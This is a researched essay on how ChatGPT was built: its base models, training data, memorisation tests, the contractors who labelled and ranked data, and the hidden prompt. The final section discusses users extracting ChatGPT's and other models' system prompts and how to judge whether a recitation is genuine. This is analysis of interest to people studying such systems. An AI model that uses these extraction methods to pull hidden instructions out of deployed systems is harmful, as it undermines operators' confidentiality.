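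The essay ends with a list that sorts its main claims by strength. The only "conclusion" is that models learn to handle new kinds of instructions by training on many kinds. The link between code and reasoning is "a hypothesis we tend to believe", and the idea that GPT-3.5 came from a larger base model than GPT-3 is "an educated guess".

**Code and reasoning.** Chain-of-thought reasoning means writing out intermediate steps before giving an answer. For example, a model asked for the price of 12 pens at 3 for £2 might first write that 12 pens make four groups of three, then that four times £2 is £8. Fu and colleagues thought this ability was probably a side effect of training on code. They wrote that GPT-3, which had no code training, couldn't do it, whereas code-davinci-002 could. Google's PaLM, with about 5% code in its training data, could do it too. Their intuition was that training on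 code helps because a program solves a problem one step at a time.

Fu and colleagues first wrote that text-davinci-001, which had instruction training but presumably little code training, could not reason this way. After Denny Zhou of Google Brain corrected them, they wrote that it could, but much less well. This weakens their argument, because a model with presumably little code training had some of the ability. Training on code may have strengthened that ability, but code-davinci-002 also had newer text, a longer context window and perhaps a different size. They acknowledged that they had only correlations and no hard evidence.

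Later work points to PPO as another possible contributor to ChatGPT's tendency to show its working. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) compared PPO with direct preference optimization, which trains on pairs of answers without a separate reward model. With the same base models and data, the PPO-trained models were far more likely to reason step by step on mathematics problems, even when the prompt contained no worked examples. PPO can't explain the ability of code-davinci-002, however, because that model came before the PPO stage.

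Writers who repeated these claims sometimes dropped the hedges. *A Survey of GPT-3 Family Large Language Models Including ChatGPT and GPT-4* (2023) states without qualification that GPT-3 lacks complex reasoning because OpenAI did not train it on code.

Fu and colleagues thought it highly likely that OpenAI had built code-davinci-002 on a new base model rather than the original GPT-3. One reason was that GPT-3's web data ended in 2019, while code-davinci-002's ended in 2021. This is fairly weak evidence, since OpenAI could have continued training GPT-3 on newer text.

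The context window was a better clue. GPT-3 represented each position in its 2,048-token window with its own set of learned numbers. It had no such numbers for position 2,049, and extending such a model beyond its training length can badly damage its performance. The essay first gave code-davinci-002's window as 4,096 tokens and later corrected this to 8,192, which strengthened the case.

OpenAI provided better evidence in its GPT-4 announcement of March 2023, which TechPowerUp's *OpenAI Unveils GPT-4, Claims to Outperform Humans in Certain Academic Benchmarks* reprinted. The company wrote that it had rebuilt its training software over two years and had trained GPT-3.5 a year earlier as a first "test run" of the system. A test run for GPT-4's pretraining would most naturally be a new pretraining run. Fu and colleagues were therefore very probably right, although the survey of October 2023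 still described code-davinci-002 as GPT-3 fine-tuned on code.

They had much less evidence for their guess about size. They speculated that GPT-3.5 might be much larger than GPT-3 if OpenAI had used a design that activates only part of the model for each token. Ye and colleagues suggested that gpt-3.5-turbo, the version of ChatGPT's model sold through the API, might be smaller than text-davinci-003, since it did worse on some tasks. It also cost a tenth as much. Both guesses could be true of different models in the series, and OpenAI had not published their sizes.

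**Apparent loss of in-context learning.** The essay claimed that ChatGPT seemed to have lost nearly all its in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt, in exchange for the ability to follow a conversation. Fu and colleagues based this on the "collective experiences of the community" because ChatGPT had no API and they could not easily run standard tests.

Once the API opened, Ye and colleagues could. In one of their tests, models read laptop reviews and judged the writer's opinion of a particular feature, such as the battery. These are the percentages each model got right:

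| Model | No examples | One example | Three examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| code-davinci-002 | 92.9 | 96.3 | 97.0 |
| text-davinci-003 | 83.8 | 85.8 | 85.9 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | 85.6 | 89.0 | 90.8 |

The chat model gained about five points from three examples, more than either of the other models. This is hard to reconcile with the essay's claim that the model lost nearly all of its in-context learning ability, at least for the March 2023 version. However, the examples may have helped mostly by showing the expected form of the answer, and OpenAI had updated ChatGPT several times since December. The results are consistent with the essay's other claim, that the base model often beat the models fine-tuned from it, although Ye and colleagues tested code-davinci-002 on only 100 samples.

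### Was ChatGPT the same model as text-davinci-003?

OpenAI released text-davinci-003 days before ChatGPT and trained both with PPO, so many users concluded that ChatGPT was text-davinci-003 with a chat window. Others found that their browser sent a different name, text-davinci-002-render, to the server with each message. Keysight also recorded this name.

This seemed to contradict the index, which listed text-davinci-002 as a FeedME model. One user suggested that OpenAI might have applied PPO on top of text-davinci-002, which would resolve the contradiction. Alternatively, "002" may have referred to the generation of the base model, or an engineer may have reused an old name.

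One user's impression suggests that ChatGPT was not the same as the public text-davinci-002 model, even though that name appeared in its web address. In *Exact model used by ChatGPT*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a later user noticed the name and tried the public model. It ran at about the same speed as ChatGPT but gave far worse answers.

Another model name, text-chat-davinci-002-20230126, briefly appeared in the website's traffic in early 2023, according to the developer of *ChatGPT API*, an unofficial software package. If the last eight digits are a date, it is four days before the update OpenAI announced on 30 January. Developers also collected a version ending in 20221122, which would be eight days before the launch. The word "chat" and the dates suggest that these belonged to a separate line of models, which OpenAI updated under their own names.

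A change in such a label can hint at when OpenAI changed something. But the company could put new weights behind an old name, or give one model two names, and no one could tell from the traffic. OpenAI's announcement in March 2023 that ChatGPT used gpt-3.5-turbo is stronger evidence, and the company's documentation listed that model separately from text-davinci-003. Together with the extra dialogue training described in the launch post, this makes it very likely that the two models were related but not identical.

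The exact relationship between ChatGPT and text-davinci-003 is less certain. Ye and colleagues wrote that OpenAI had built gpt-3.5-turbo on text-davinci-003, while Fu and colleagues had described ChatGPT as a sibling of text-davinci-003. The product description given by Ye and colleagues compares gpt-3.5-turbo with text-davinci-003 only on price.

### The knowledge cutoff

A model's knowledge cutoff is the date after which its pretraining data contains no text, or almost none. In the index, OpenAI said the GPT-3.5 series was trained on data from before the fourth quarter of 2021. *Analysis of ChatGPT on Source Code* (2023) gives a cutoff of June 2021 for the code-davinci-002 generation of models, and OpenAI's documentation page *GPT-3.5 Turbo* gives 1 September 2021 for the chat model. All three are compatible, because the index gave only an outer limit for the whole series.

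The cutoff applies to pretraining. ChatGPT's trainers wrote their conversations afterward and could have mentioned more recent events, and OpenAI could also put a date in the prompt. So when ChatGPT stated its cutoff, the answer did not necessarily reflect its training data.

OpenAI's pages were not always reliable about release dates. *Analysis of ChatGPT on Source Code* dates text-davinci-003 to 15 March 2022, but OpenAI announced it as new in its newsletter at the end of November. The most likely explanation is that OpenAI edited an announcement from March to mention the newer model.

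### From the launch post to GPT-3's texts

Neither the launch post nor the index named the texts used to train ChatGPT's base model. In December 2022, readers could still follow references from one document to the next. The launch post pointed to InstructGPT, and OpenAI's model card for InstructGPT, a short technical summary, said that those models started from GPT-3 and listed the sources of GPT-3's data. The GPT-3 paper gave the amounts.

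Brown and colleagues trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens from five datasets. One came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and used monthly collections from 2016 to 2019. The researchers kept pages that resembled higher-quality text and removed near-duplicates, which cut 45 terabytes of compressed text to 570 gigabytes. Another, WebText2, consisted of pages that Reddit users had linked to. According to *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), a link needed at least 3 "karma", Reddit's measure of net votes, and the collection ran to October 2018. The other three datasets were English Wikipedia and two collections of books that OpenAI did not identify.

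| Dataset | Size (billion tokens) | Share of training | Tokens read (billion) | Times read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl, filtered | 410 | 60% | 180 | 0.44 |
| WebText2 | 19 | 22% | 66 | 2.9 |
| Books1 | 12 | 8% | 24 | 1.9 |
| Books2 | 55 | 8% | 24 | 0.43 |
| Wikipedia | 3 | 3% | 9 | 3.4 |

The fourth column multiplies each share by 300 billion. For Wikipedia, 3% of 300 billion is 9 billion tokens. The dataset held about 3 billion, so training went through it about three times. Brown and colleagues' figure of 3.4 differs because they rounded the share and the size. Training covered less than half of the filtered Common Crawl, so on average a Wikipedia passage appeared nearly eight times as often as one from the crawl. The researchers accepted a little overfitting to train on better text.

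(The WebText2 row doesn't quite add up, since 66 divided by 19 is about 3.5. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* puts the dataset at 22.9 billion tokens, which would give the 2.9 in the table.)

These figures circulated as a description of ChatGPT's training data, but the model card described models that started from GPT-3, and ChatGPT started from GPT-3.5. The list has no dedicated source of computer code, while code-davinci-002's data included billions of lines of it, some from public repositories on GitHub. The list also stops in 2019. OpenAI may well have used newer versions of the same sources, but nothing it published shows that it kept the same proportions. If half the new mixture was code, for example, Wikipedia's share could have been much smaller than 3%.

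In *Data Mixture Inference*, Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2024) later found an indirect way to estimate how much code OpenAI had been working with, using the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Developers build the tokenizer from a sample of text before training the model. Starting from single bytes, an algorithm merges the most frequent neighbouring pair into a new token and repeats this thousands of times. The order of the merges therefore gives evidence of what the sample contained. For instance, an early merge of a semicolon with a line break suggests a lot of code.

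If $\alpha_i$ is the unknown share of category $i$ in the sample, and $c_{i,p}^{(t)}$ is how often pair $p$ occurs in that category at step $t$, the pair $m^{(t)}$ that the algorithm actually merged must satisfy

$$\sum_i \alpha_i\, c_{i,m^{(t)}}^{(t)} \ge \sum_i \alpha_i\, c_{i,p}^{(t)} \quad \text{for every other pair } p.$$

Each merge rules out some mixtures. The researchers counted pairs in their own samples of web pages, books, code and other text, then looked for the mixture that conflicted least with the merges. When they tested this method on their own tokenizers, trained on five types of English text, the typical error was about one percentage point.

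An estimated 63% of the data used to train GPT-3.5's tokenizer was code, whereas GPT-2's tokenizer was trained almost entirely on English text. This suggests that code had become a much higher priority than the GPT-3 table would indicate. But 63% is not an estimate of the share of code in ChatGPT's pretraining data, because OpenAI did not have to train the model on the same mixture as the tokenizer, and developers often design a tokenizer with future models in mind.

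### Twitter and Reddit

Twitter may also have been a source of training text. Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI who had bought Twitter that autumn, tweeted on 4 December 2022 that he had just learned OpenAI "had access to Twitter database for training" and that he had paused that access. Business Standard's *CEO Elon Musk pauses OpenAI chatbot's access to Twitter's database* (2022) reported the tweet, and Fortune (2022) quoted it a week later.

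As Twitter's owner, Musk was in a position to know about the access, but he did not say when it had begun, how much data OpenAI had taken, or whether any of it had gone into ChatGPT. He also paused it too late to affect the base model, which had finished training early that year. In April 2023, during a dispute with Microsoft, OpenAI's largest backer, he threatened legal action over the use of Twitter's data, according to Fortune (2023). Neither statement shows that ChatGPT was trained on the database.

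In the same week, Reddit decided to charge large companies for access to its data, and its chief executive cited the companies' use of the data to train language models. GPT-3's known connection to Reddit was through WebText2, which contained the pages that Reddit users linked to. The dataset's description does not mention the users' conversations.

### Testing for books

Less was known about the two book collections than about anything else in the GPT-3 table. *Speak, Memory* (Chang, Soni and colleagues, 2023) tested the newer models directly to find out which books they had memorized.

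The researchers took 571 works of English-language fiction, published between 1749 and 2020, and drew 100 short passages from each. Every passage contained one character's name and no other names. They masked the name and asked the model to fill it in. In one sample passage, somebody in a hat comes through a door with a cup of tea. The answer is Gerty, which a reader could hardly work out from the scene. Always guessing "Mary", the most common name in the data, would be right 0.6% of the time. One of the researchers tried the task without looking anything up and got none right.

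ChatGPT (gpt-3.5-turbo) gave the right name for 82% of the passages from *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, 43% from the first Harry Potter book and 30% from *1984*. GPT-4 scored 98%, 76% and 57%. Scores this far above the baseline show that the models had memorised something about these texts, including books still in copyright.

Scores were low for most books. ChatGPT averaged 10.8% on science fiction and fantasy and 7.2% on novels from before 1923, but only 1.6% on bestsellers and 0.9% on English-language fiction from outside the United States and Britain. The last figure is barely better than guessing "Mary" every time. It doesn't show that those books were missing from the training data, because a model can be trained on a book once and retain too little to pass this test.

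A high score doesn't show that OpenAI trained on a copy of the book, either. The researchers searched the web for ten-word strings from each book and found that GPT-4 did better on books with more matches. The rank correlation between its scores and Google matches was 0.74 for books from before 1928 and 0.37 for later ones. Many matches for copyrighted books came from study guides and from quotations on sites such as Goodreads. ChatGPT could have learned much of Harry Potter from such pages without being trained on the full novel.

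The researchers could check the method against known data in one case. BERT, an older Google model, scored close to zero on nearly every leading title but 13% on *Fifty Shades of Grey*. They then found the novel in BookCorpus, one of BERT's published training sources. Nobody outside OpenAI could make the same check for ChatGPT.

Memorisation also distorts other tests. The researchers gave ChatGPT 250-word passages and asked when each book was first published. ChatGPT's answers were off by an average of 3.3 years for the 10% of books GPT-4 had memorised best, and by 29.8 years for the 10% it had memorised least. A test on famous novels alone would make ChatGPT look very good at dating prose, when it was probably identifying the books and reproducing memorised dates.

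### How OpenAI describes its data now

OpenAI's help page *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* lists three main sources of training data: publicly available information on the internet, information OpenAI gets through third parties, and information that users, human trainers and researchers provide or generate. It also says that OpenAI increasingly uses synthetic data, which models help to write. The page covers more kinds of source than the GPT-3 paper but, unlike that paper, names no datasets and gives no quantities. Because OpenAI still updates the page, it describes current practice and can't fill the gaps in what is known about the 2022 model.

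OpenAI also writes there that its models do not store copies of their training data and that ChatGPT does not "copy and paste" from it. The first statement is true in the sense that a model's weights are numbers, not stored files. But a model can reproduce passages that appeared many times in its training data, as ChatGPT's score on *Alice* suggests. OpenAI acknowledges this possibility on the same page, saying that it removes duplicate content to reduce the risk of repeating training data.

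## Who wrote and ranked the training conversations?

In its launch post, OpenAI called the people who wrote and ranked ChatGPT's conversations "AI trainers" and didn't say who they were, where they lived or who employed them. It had disclosed much more about the people who produced the data for InstructGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* explained how OpenAI had chosen them and what it had told them to do, and gave the ages, nationalities and education of about half of them.

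### The InstructGPT labelers

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, an online marketplace for freelancers, and Scale AI, a company that supplies AI developers with labelled data. The contractors worked on the project full time, and OpenAI kept the team small so that its researchers could stay in close contact with them.

In a four-part screening test, candidates flagged sensitive text, ranked several model answers to the same prompt, wrote replies to delicate prompts, and listed the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise sensitive speech. The researchers had done the flagging and ranking themselves, and they looked for candidates who agreed with them at least 75% of the time. For the written replies, they wanted an average score of 6 out of 7. These thresholds were flexible, and the final choice was subjective. OpenAI could not legally hire by demographic,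 so it used the fourth part to help find a team that could spot offensive text about many different groups.

The test favoured people who already judged answers much as OpenAI's researchers did. The researchers also wrote the instructions and settled unclear cases in a shared chat room. They acknowledged that they had therefore trained the model on their own preferences as well as the labelers'.

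Screening doesn't seem to have made the labelers more consistent with one another, though. The screened labelers agreed on 72.6% of comparisons, while a second group, whom OpenAI hired from the same two sources without the test, agreed on 77.3%. Researchers on an earlier OpenAI project on summarising text agreed with each other 73% of the time, so the contractors' level of disagreement was not unusual.

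To save money, OpenAI usually had only one contractor judge each comparison. If labelers judge independently and all side with the majority view equally often, each must do so about 84% of the time for two of them to agree 72.6% of the time, because $0.84^2 + 0.16^2 \approx 0.73$. On that assumption, a larger group would have reversed roughly one in six of the single-labeler judgments.

The labelers worked on a web page. They scored each answer from 1 to 7 and marked any problems, then ranked all the answers, with ties allowed. They had to guess what the customer wanted from the prompt alone and could skip a task if it was very unclear.

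OpenAI revised the instructions during the project. The long excerpt in the paper comes from the final evaluation, which usually put truthfulness and harmlessness first. The training data had the opposite priorities, so it is a mistake to quote the excerpt as the rules behind the training. Its examples are still useful. An answer shouldn't assume that "football" means the American game. If a user asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail, the answer should reject the premise instead of calling the matter unclear. In borderline cases, labelers were to choose the answer they would rather get from a customer assistant.

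Nineteen labelers answered a voluntary, anonymous survey. The nationality percentages fit 18 respondents: four Filipinos, four Bangladeshis, three Americans and one from each of seven other countries. Fourteen of the 19 were under 35, and 17 had a university degree. Seventeen agreed that their pay was fair and nobody disagreed, but OpenAI was surveying its own contractors, and about half of the team didn't reply.

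Of the labelers, 53% gave their ethnicity as Southeast Asian. The published list of ethnicities has no South Asian category, so some of the Bangladeshis probably chose Southeast Asian as the nearest. Later writers have sometimes misread these figures. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how AI developers decide on their models' values, gives 53% as the share of labelers located in Southeast Asia.

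*Structured Like a Language Model*, an academic essay from December 2022, said the labelers were hired from "microtasking platforms". That phrase suggests strangers doing piecework, and it poorly describes a full-time team with an onboarding process and a chat room. The essay also said that OpenAI's account of how it trained the labelers could have been written about the language model. The comparison is fair because OpenAI also corrected the labelers' judgment while they were correcting the model's.

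### Three different jobs

Press reports about OpenAI's contractors began to appear in January 2023, and readers often took them all to be about the people who had taught ChatGPT to answer. The reports covered different kinds of work, which feed into a chatbot in different ways:

| Job | What the worker receives | What the worker produces | What OpenAI trains with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing demonstrations | A prompt, or a request to invent one | A good answer, or both sides of a conversation | The language model, by supervised fine-tuning |
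| Ranking answers | A prompt and several model answers | An order from best to worst | The reward model |
| Labelling harmful text | A passage of text | A category, such as hate speech | A filter that detects similar text |

Suppose a user asks what to do about a neighbour's barking dog. Someone writing demonstrations might write a reply suggesting a friendly talk with the neighbour. Someone ranking answers would put that reply above one that recommends poison. Someone labelling harmful text might see only the passage about poison and mark it as violent, without considering what a good reply would be.

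The same person can do more than one of these jobs. InstructGPT's contractors wrote demonstrations, ranked answers and flagged sexual and violent content. The task a press report describes therefore matters more than the worker's employer or country.

### ChatGPT's reviewers

OpenAI gave its fullest description of the ranking job for ChatGPT on 16 February 2023, after users had complained about political bias. *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?* (2023) called the workers "reviewers" and said that they followed written guidelines to rate possible outputs for a range of example inputs. The guidelines ranged from specific instructions, such as not completing requests for illegal content, to broader ones, such as avoiding a position on controversial topics. OpenAI held weekly meetings with the reviewers to answer questions and clarify the guidance.

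OpenAI published the part of the guidelines on political and controversial topics. Kopytoff (2023) reported in *‘I can’t answer that’* that the chatbot was supposed to refuse requests for pornography, and to answer questions about subjects like racism by describing people's viewpoints without judging any group to be good or bad. These rules help to explain ChatGPT's cautious tone. But OpenAI published them eleven weeks after the launch and had updated the model several times by then, so the first version's trainers may have had different instructions.

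The post did not give the number of reviewers or their pay, employers or countries. OpenAI wrote that it was working to share aggregated demographic information about them, because their backgrounds could introduce bias. *Decoding Alignment*, published two and a half years later, found no further information about the people who labelled data for GPT-4 or the work that followed it.

### Labelling harmful text in Kenya

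The best-documented report on OpenAI's contractors is *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023), which TIME published on 18 January 2023. It describes about three dozen people in Kenya who labelled text for OpenAI through Sama, an outsourcing company based in San Francisco. Perrigo interviewed four of them and read hundreds of pages of internal documents, including payslips.

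OpenAI began sending Sama text in November 2021, under three contracts worth about $200,000. Three teams of workers labelled descriptions of sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. The passages ranged from about 100 to well over 1,000 words, and some described child abuse, torture or suicide in graphic detail. All four workers said the job had left them mentally scarred. One had recurring visions after reading a description of a man having sex with a dog in front of a child.

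Sama disputed parts of this account. Three workers told Perrigo that the company expected them to label 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, or one every two to four minutes. Sama said the figure was 70, or about one every eight minutes. The workers said counselling was rare and unhelpful, and two said they had been offered only group sessions. Sama replied that employees could see licensed therapists at any time, alone or in groups.

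According to the report, workers took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour, depending on seniority and performance. Sama gave a range of $1.46 to $3.74 after tax but declined to say which roles earned close to the top. Even Sama's lower figure was below the $1.52 minimum wage for a receptionist in Nairobi at the time. OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour, which Sama said also had to cover infrastructure, benefits and supervisors' salaries. OpenAI said that it had set no productivity targets and that Sama was responsible for pay and mental health support. It also said it had understood that workers could refuse tasks without penalty and that Sama would limit their exposure to explicit material.

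The work ended in March 2022, eight months early. In February, Sama had also started a pilot project, apparently unrelated to ChatGPT, to collect sexual and violent images for OpenAI. Sama delivered 1,400 images, and a billing document listed some under OpenAI's code for child sexual abuse. Sama said it cancelled all its OpenAI work because OpenAI had added illegal categories to its instructions after the project began. OpenAI called this a miscommunication. It said it had never wanted such images and had not opened them. The four workers told Perrigo that managers had instead attributed the cancellation to TIME's investigation of Sama's work for Facebook, published on 14 February. Three days after that article, Sama's chief executive told senior staff that the company would wind down the OpenAI work. The labelers lost a bonus of about $70 a month for explicit content, and some lost their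 jobs.

The Kenyan workers did the third job in the table. OpenAI confirmed that they had contributed to a tool for detecting toxic content, which it later built into ChatGPT, and to efforts to remove such content from training data. TIME's headline claim that they helped make ChatGPT less toxic is therefore well supported. Nothing in the article suggests that they wrote ChatGPT's training conversations or ranked its answers, so it isn't evidence that the model's manner or opinions came from them.

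It is less clear which training data the labels helped to clean. ChatGPT's base model finished training in early 2022, only months after the labelling began, so the labels probably came too late to filter most of its pretraining text. OpenAI's statement referred to the training data of "tools like ChatGPT", which could mean later models.

Perrigo also wrote that OpenAI did not disclose the names of its outsourcing companies. OpenAI had named Upwork and Scale AI in the InstructGPT paper ten months earlier, though the paper did not cover the filter work.

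### Contractors elsewhere

Nine days after TIME's report, Semafor's *OpenAI has hired an army of contractors to make basic coding obsolete* (2023) described a much larger workforce. It cited people familiar with the matter who said OpenAI had hired about 1,000 remote contractors over six months, in regions such as Latin America and Eastern Europe. OpenAI's chief executive had recently said the company had 375 employees. OpenAI declined to comment on its hiring.

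About 40% of the contractors were programmers, who were creating examples for OpenAI's models to learn from. One developer in South America told Semafor about the unpaid, five-hour entrance test. He had to explain in English how he would approach a coding problem and then solve it. If he found a bug, he had to describe it and say how to correct it, instead of just fixing it. This is the demonstration job applied to code, although the developer had not been hired at the time and knew only the test.

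The other 60% did "data labeling", which Semafor described generally as creating sets of images, audio clips and other information. That could include ranking chatbot answers, but Semafor didn't say so. The hiring began around July 2022, so some of these people may well have worked on ChatGPT before its release, though Semafor didn't report that any had. Its figure of 1,000 is not an estimate of the number of ChatGPT trainers.

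Low-paid contractors worked on OpenAI's systems in the United States as well as in poorer countries. In May 2023, NBC News reported on US contractors who earned about $15 an hour labelling images and predicting what text a model should produce next. Predicting text resembles writing demonstrations, but the description is too loose to connect this work with the conversations used for the November 2022 model.

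### What later reporting added

Journalists also interviewed people who did the ranking. In an interview published by NPR Illinois (2023) that June, the reporter Josh Dzieza said that much of the work on chatbots was moving to the United States because companies needed fluent English and specialist knowledge. Some people there earned $30 an hour or more for assessing chatbot responses. One worker he had met earned about $3 an hour and did not know which company he was working for. If many workers don't know this, interviews with them can't always establish whose model they trained.

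A later example does mention ChatGPT. Nieman Lab described a freelance journalist in California who joined Outlier, a platform run by Scale AI, in 2024. She used a rubric to rate responses in real, anonymised chats from products like Meta AI or ChatGPT, mostly for $17 to $20 an hour. (Whether users had agreed to this is a separate matter. A proposed class action, reported in Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*, alleges that they had not.)

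Scale AI had supplied some of InstructGPT's labelers, and OpenAI was phasing out its work with the company in June 2025, according to Fortune's *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup’s Meta deal* (2025). It is plausible that Scale also supplied trainers for the first ChatGPT, but this is an inference from its earlier and later work for OpenAI.

OpenAI has since sought more specialised workers. beSpacific's *Inside the OpenAI project where freelancers train ChatGPT*, which reproduces part of a Business Insider report, describes a project run through the startup Handshake AI that pays freelancers at least $50 an hour to create material about their own occupations, from farming to commercial flying. Their work is closer to writing demonstrations than to ranking. Their pay is at least 25 times the $2 an hour that the best-paid Kenyan labelers took home, according to TIME.

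Workers in Kenya began to organise. *In Nairobi's Silicon Savanna, African workers are taking on Big Tech* (Hellerstein, 2023) covered moderators for TikTok, Meta and ChatGPT who were demanding that the companies acknowledge the harm the work had done. "Moderator" is slightly misleading for the people in TIME's report, who labelled text to train a filter before ChatGPT had any users. By March 2026, Kenyan workers had formed the Data Labelers Association, and *'AI Is African Intelligence'* (Koebler, 2026) reported that people doing this kind of work were still underpaid.

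The long-running Kenyan court cases against Sama concern its work for Meta, not its work on ChatGPT. According to WHIO, former Facebook moderators accused Sama and Meta of low pay and inadequate mental health support, and the companies had been in court since 2022. The accusations resemble those in TIME's report. In April 2026, Sama announced 1,108 layoffs after Meta ended a large contract. That November, Perrigo (2026) reported in *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits*, based on a letter to creditors, that the company was closing and selling its assets.

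## What text did the model receive when a user sent a message?

When a user sent ChatGPT a message, OpenAI's software added it to the end of a longer prompt and gave the whole text to the model. The prompt began with a few lines of instructions the user couldn't see, followed by the earlier messages of the conversation, each labeled to show who had written it. The model continued this text, and the website displayed the continuation as ChatGPT's answer.

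### One prompt for every message

The software had to include the earlier messages every time because a language model keeps nothing between calls. Willison, quoting an engineer at Anthropic, another AI company, explains that a model's weights stay the same after training, sometimes for months. The engineer said that tens of thousands of servers load the same unchanging file to run Anthropic's model, Claude. If ChatGPT ran in a similar way, two messages from one conversation could go to different machines, and the second machine would have the first message only if the prompt included it.

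The programmer Loïc Faugeron (2023) gave the example of telling a chatbot his name, getting a friendly greeting, and then asking what his name is. If the software sends only the question, the prompt doesn't contain the answer. Faugeron solved this by pasting his first message and the greeting above the question, with "User:" or "Chatbot:" in front of each. The model can then find the name in the text.

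A model that receives a transcript like this may write the chatbot's line and then the user's next line, since transcripts usually continue that way. Developers prevented this with a stop sequence, a string of characters at which the software cuts off the output. Willison (2022), in *You are GPT-3*, admired a prompt of this kind about six weeks before ChatGPT came out. GPT-3 wrote commands for a programming tool, and the software stopped it just before the tool's results would appear, so that it couldn't make them up. The prompt also told the model that it was GPT-3.

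Some early users of ChatGPT understood this. *Pair Programming with Large Language Models for Sampling and Estimation of Copulas* (2023), in which researchers wrote statistical software with ChatGPT's help, explained that the program had no memory of the conversation and only appeared to remember it because each prompt included the whole history. The method is still in use. OpenAI's current developer guide, *Conversation state*, tells developers who manage the history themselves to add the model's last answer to their next request.

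### The instructions users found in the first week

Within days of the launch, users got the model to recite the very short instructions at the top of its prompt. The instructions called the model "Assistant" and described it as a large language model trained by OpenAI. They also gave a knowledge cutoff of September 2021 and the current date, and ended with the line "Browsing: disabled".

If that was the whole text, it contained no rules about tone, politics or dangerous requests, so ChatGPT's politeness and refusals must have come almost entirely from training.

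The name "Assistant" also appeared in a story the chatbot wrote when Lopez (2022) tried it for The New York Times in *ChatGPT is Social Media's Newest Star*. The story was about an AI program called Assistant that was built to answer questions and ended up leading a new world order. This is weak support, since "assistant" is an obvious name for such a program.

Microsoft's documentation is better evidence that the recited opening was real. Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models through its own cloud service, and its *Chat Markup Language ChatML (Preview)* advises developers who want a model to behave like the ChatGPT website to start the prompt with the same sentence, "Assistant is a large language model trained by OpenAI." Microsoft worked closely with OpenAI and was in a position to know the real wording, but the recited text had been public for months by then, and anyone could have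 copied it.

### How to judge a recited prompt

A model asked for its instructions generates the answer one token at a time, so it can copy the start of its prompt or write text that only looks like a prompt.

One way to check whether the model has invented a prompt is to ask for it in separate conversations and in different ways. If the same text comes back word for word, it probably has a common source. If an invented prompt had ten places where the model might choose either of two wordings with equal probability, a second attempt would have only a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching the first in all ten. When OpenAI added a "study mode" to ChatGPT, Willison (2025) got the same instructions through several approaches and concluded that they were probably the real ones.

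The common source might be training rather than the prompt. Models can reproduce passages memorised in training, and some have strong tendencies that nobody put in a prompt, such as text-davinci-002's bias towards the number 97.

A correct date is stronger evidence of hidden text. The model's weights are fixed, so if it gives 1 December on 1 December and 2 December the next day, it must be getting the date from its prompt. When Willison asked GPT-5 for the date through the API in August 2025, it answered correctly, although he had not supplied the date. He then added an instruction to speak French, and it gave the same date in French. His instruction had evidently been added to the hidden text and had not replaced it.

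The date is evidence that hidden text exists, but not that the rest of a recitation is accurate. Another user had obtained a longer version of GPT-5's instructions, which included a wordiness setting of 3 out of 10. Willison could not confirm the text directly, but he suspected it was accurate because a search of the code-sharing site GitHub showed that a similar prompt had leaked from ChatGPT before. When he asked the model about the setting without mentioning a number, its answer was also about 3 out of 10.

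The ChatGPT text from the first week did well on two checks: different users got the same few lines, and the date in them changed to match the current day.

A model asked for its prompt may accurately copy a different text. In July 2025, a user reportedly got Grok 4 Heavy, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, to print its instructions. Willison pointed out that Grok could search the web and might have found the published prompt of the ordinary Grok 4 instead. ChatGPT couldn't search the web in December 2022, so its recitations could not have come from a web search.

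Failing to reproduce a recitation doesn't prove that it was false, either. In *New knowledge cutoff date*, a thread on OpenAI's forum from September 2023, users noticed that ChatGPT had started giving January 2022 as its cutoff, but one person couldn't replicate this. Another had already said that the new date applied only to GPT-4, while GPT-3.5 still gave September 2021. People can get different answers simply because they are using different models.

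### A disputed prompt

In 2024, Dallas Card, a researcher at the University of Michigan, examined a post on Twitter (by then called X) that claimed to reveal ChatGPT's full instructions and had been seen nearly two million times. Much of the text described tools, such as the one for making images. More provocative lines told the model never to write a summary of more than 80 words and asked for variety in the gender and race of people in pictures. The post presented these instructions as the reason ChatGPT had got worse.

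The author invited readers to try it. Card did, several times over a few weeks, and consistently got a long set of instructions. Card could change the wording of the request slightly and get the same result, which suggested that the text was real. But the provocative lines were missing, and many other people seemed to have the same experience. Card then compared the post with a demonstration video its author had published. The text in the video matched Card's results and contradicted the post.

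Some of the missing lines had near-duplicates in a Reddit post from the previous October. Card considered several explanations:

- Generation is partly random, so the odd versions could be flukes. This could account for small differences but hardly for whole paragraphs.
- OpenAI changes its instructions and may test different versions on different users.
- Somebody made the lines up, perhaps by adding to a genuine prompt. Card thought this was perhaps the most likely.
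- Somebody planted fake prompts on the web, and a later model learned them in training. Card called this idle speculation.

Card also suggested that the author might have checked that the method worked and then posted someone else's text without comparing it with the method's output. This explanation fits the video better than deliberate deception, since a forger would have had little reason to publish evidence against the forgery.

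The evidence against the disputed lines is less complete than the evidence for the rest. The video shows only that they were absent from that one session. They could have appeared in October because the later author copied an invention, or because OpenAI had used such lines for a while and then removed them. Nobody outside the company could check. Card knew of no careful study that had tested methods of extracting prompts on systems whose prompts were known, so it is hard to say how often a model recites its prompt incorrectly.

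ChatGPT's first-week instructions were easier to assess because they were only a few lines long, which left little room for embellishment, and because OpenAI published something very similar within three months.

### ChatML and the three roles

OpenAI opened the API for ChatGPT's model on 1 March 2023 and announced that the model received conversations in a format called Chat Markup Language, or ChatML. OpenAI gave the details in a short document, which it described as a preview of the underlying format. Each message had a header identifying who wrote it, followed by the contents. There were three roles: "system" for instructions, "user" for the person and "assistant" for the model. Special tokens marked where each message started and ended.

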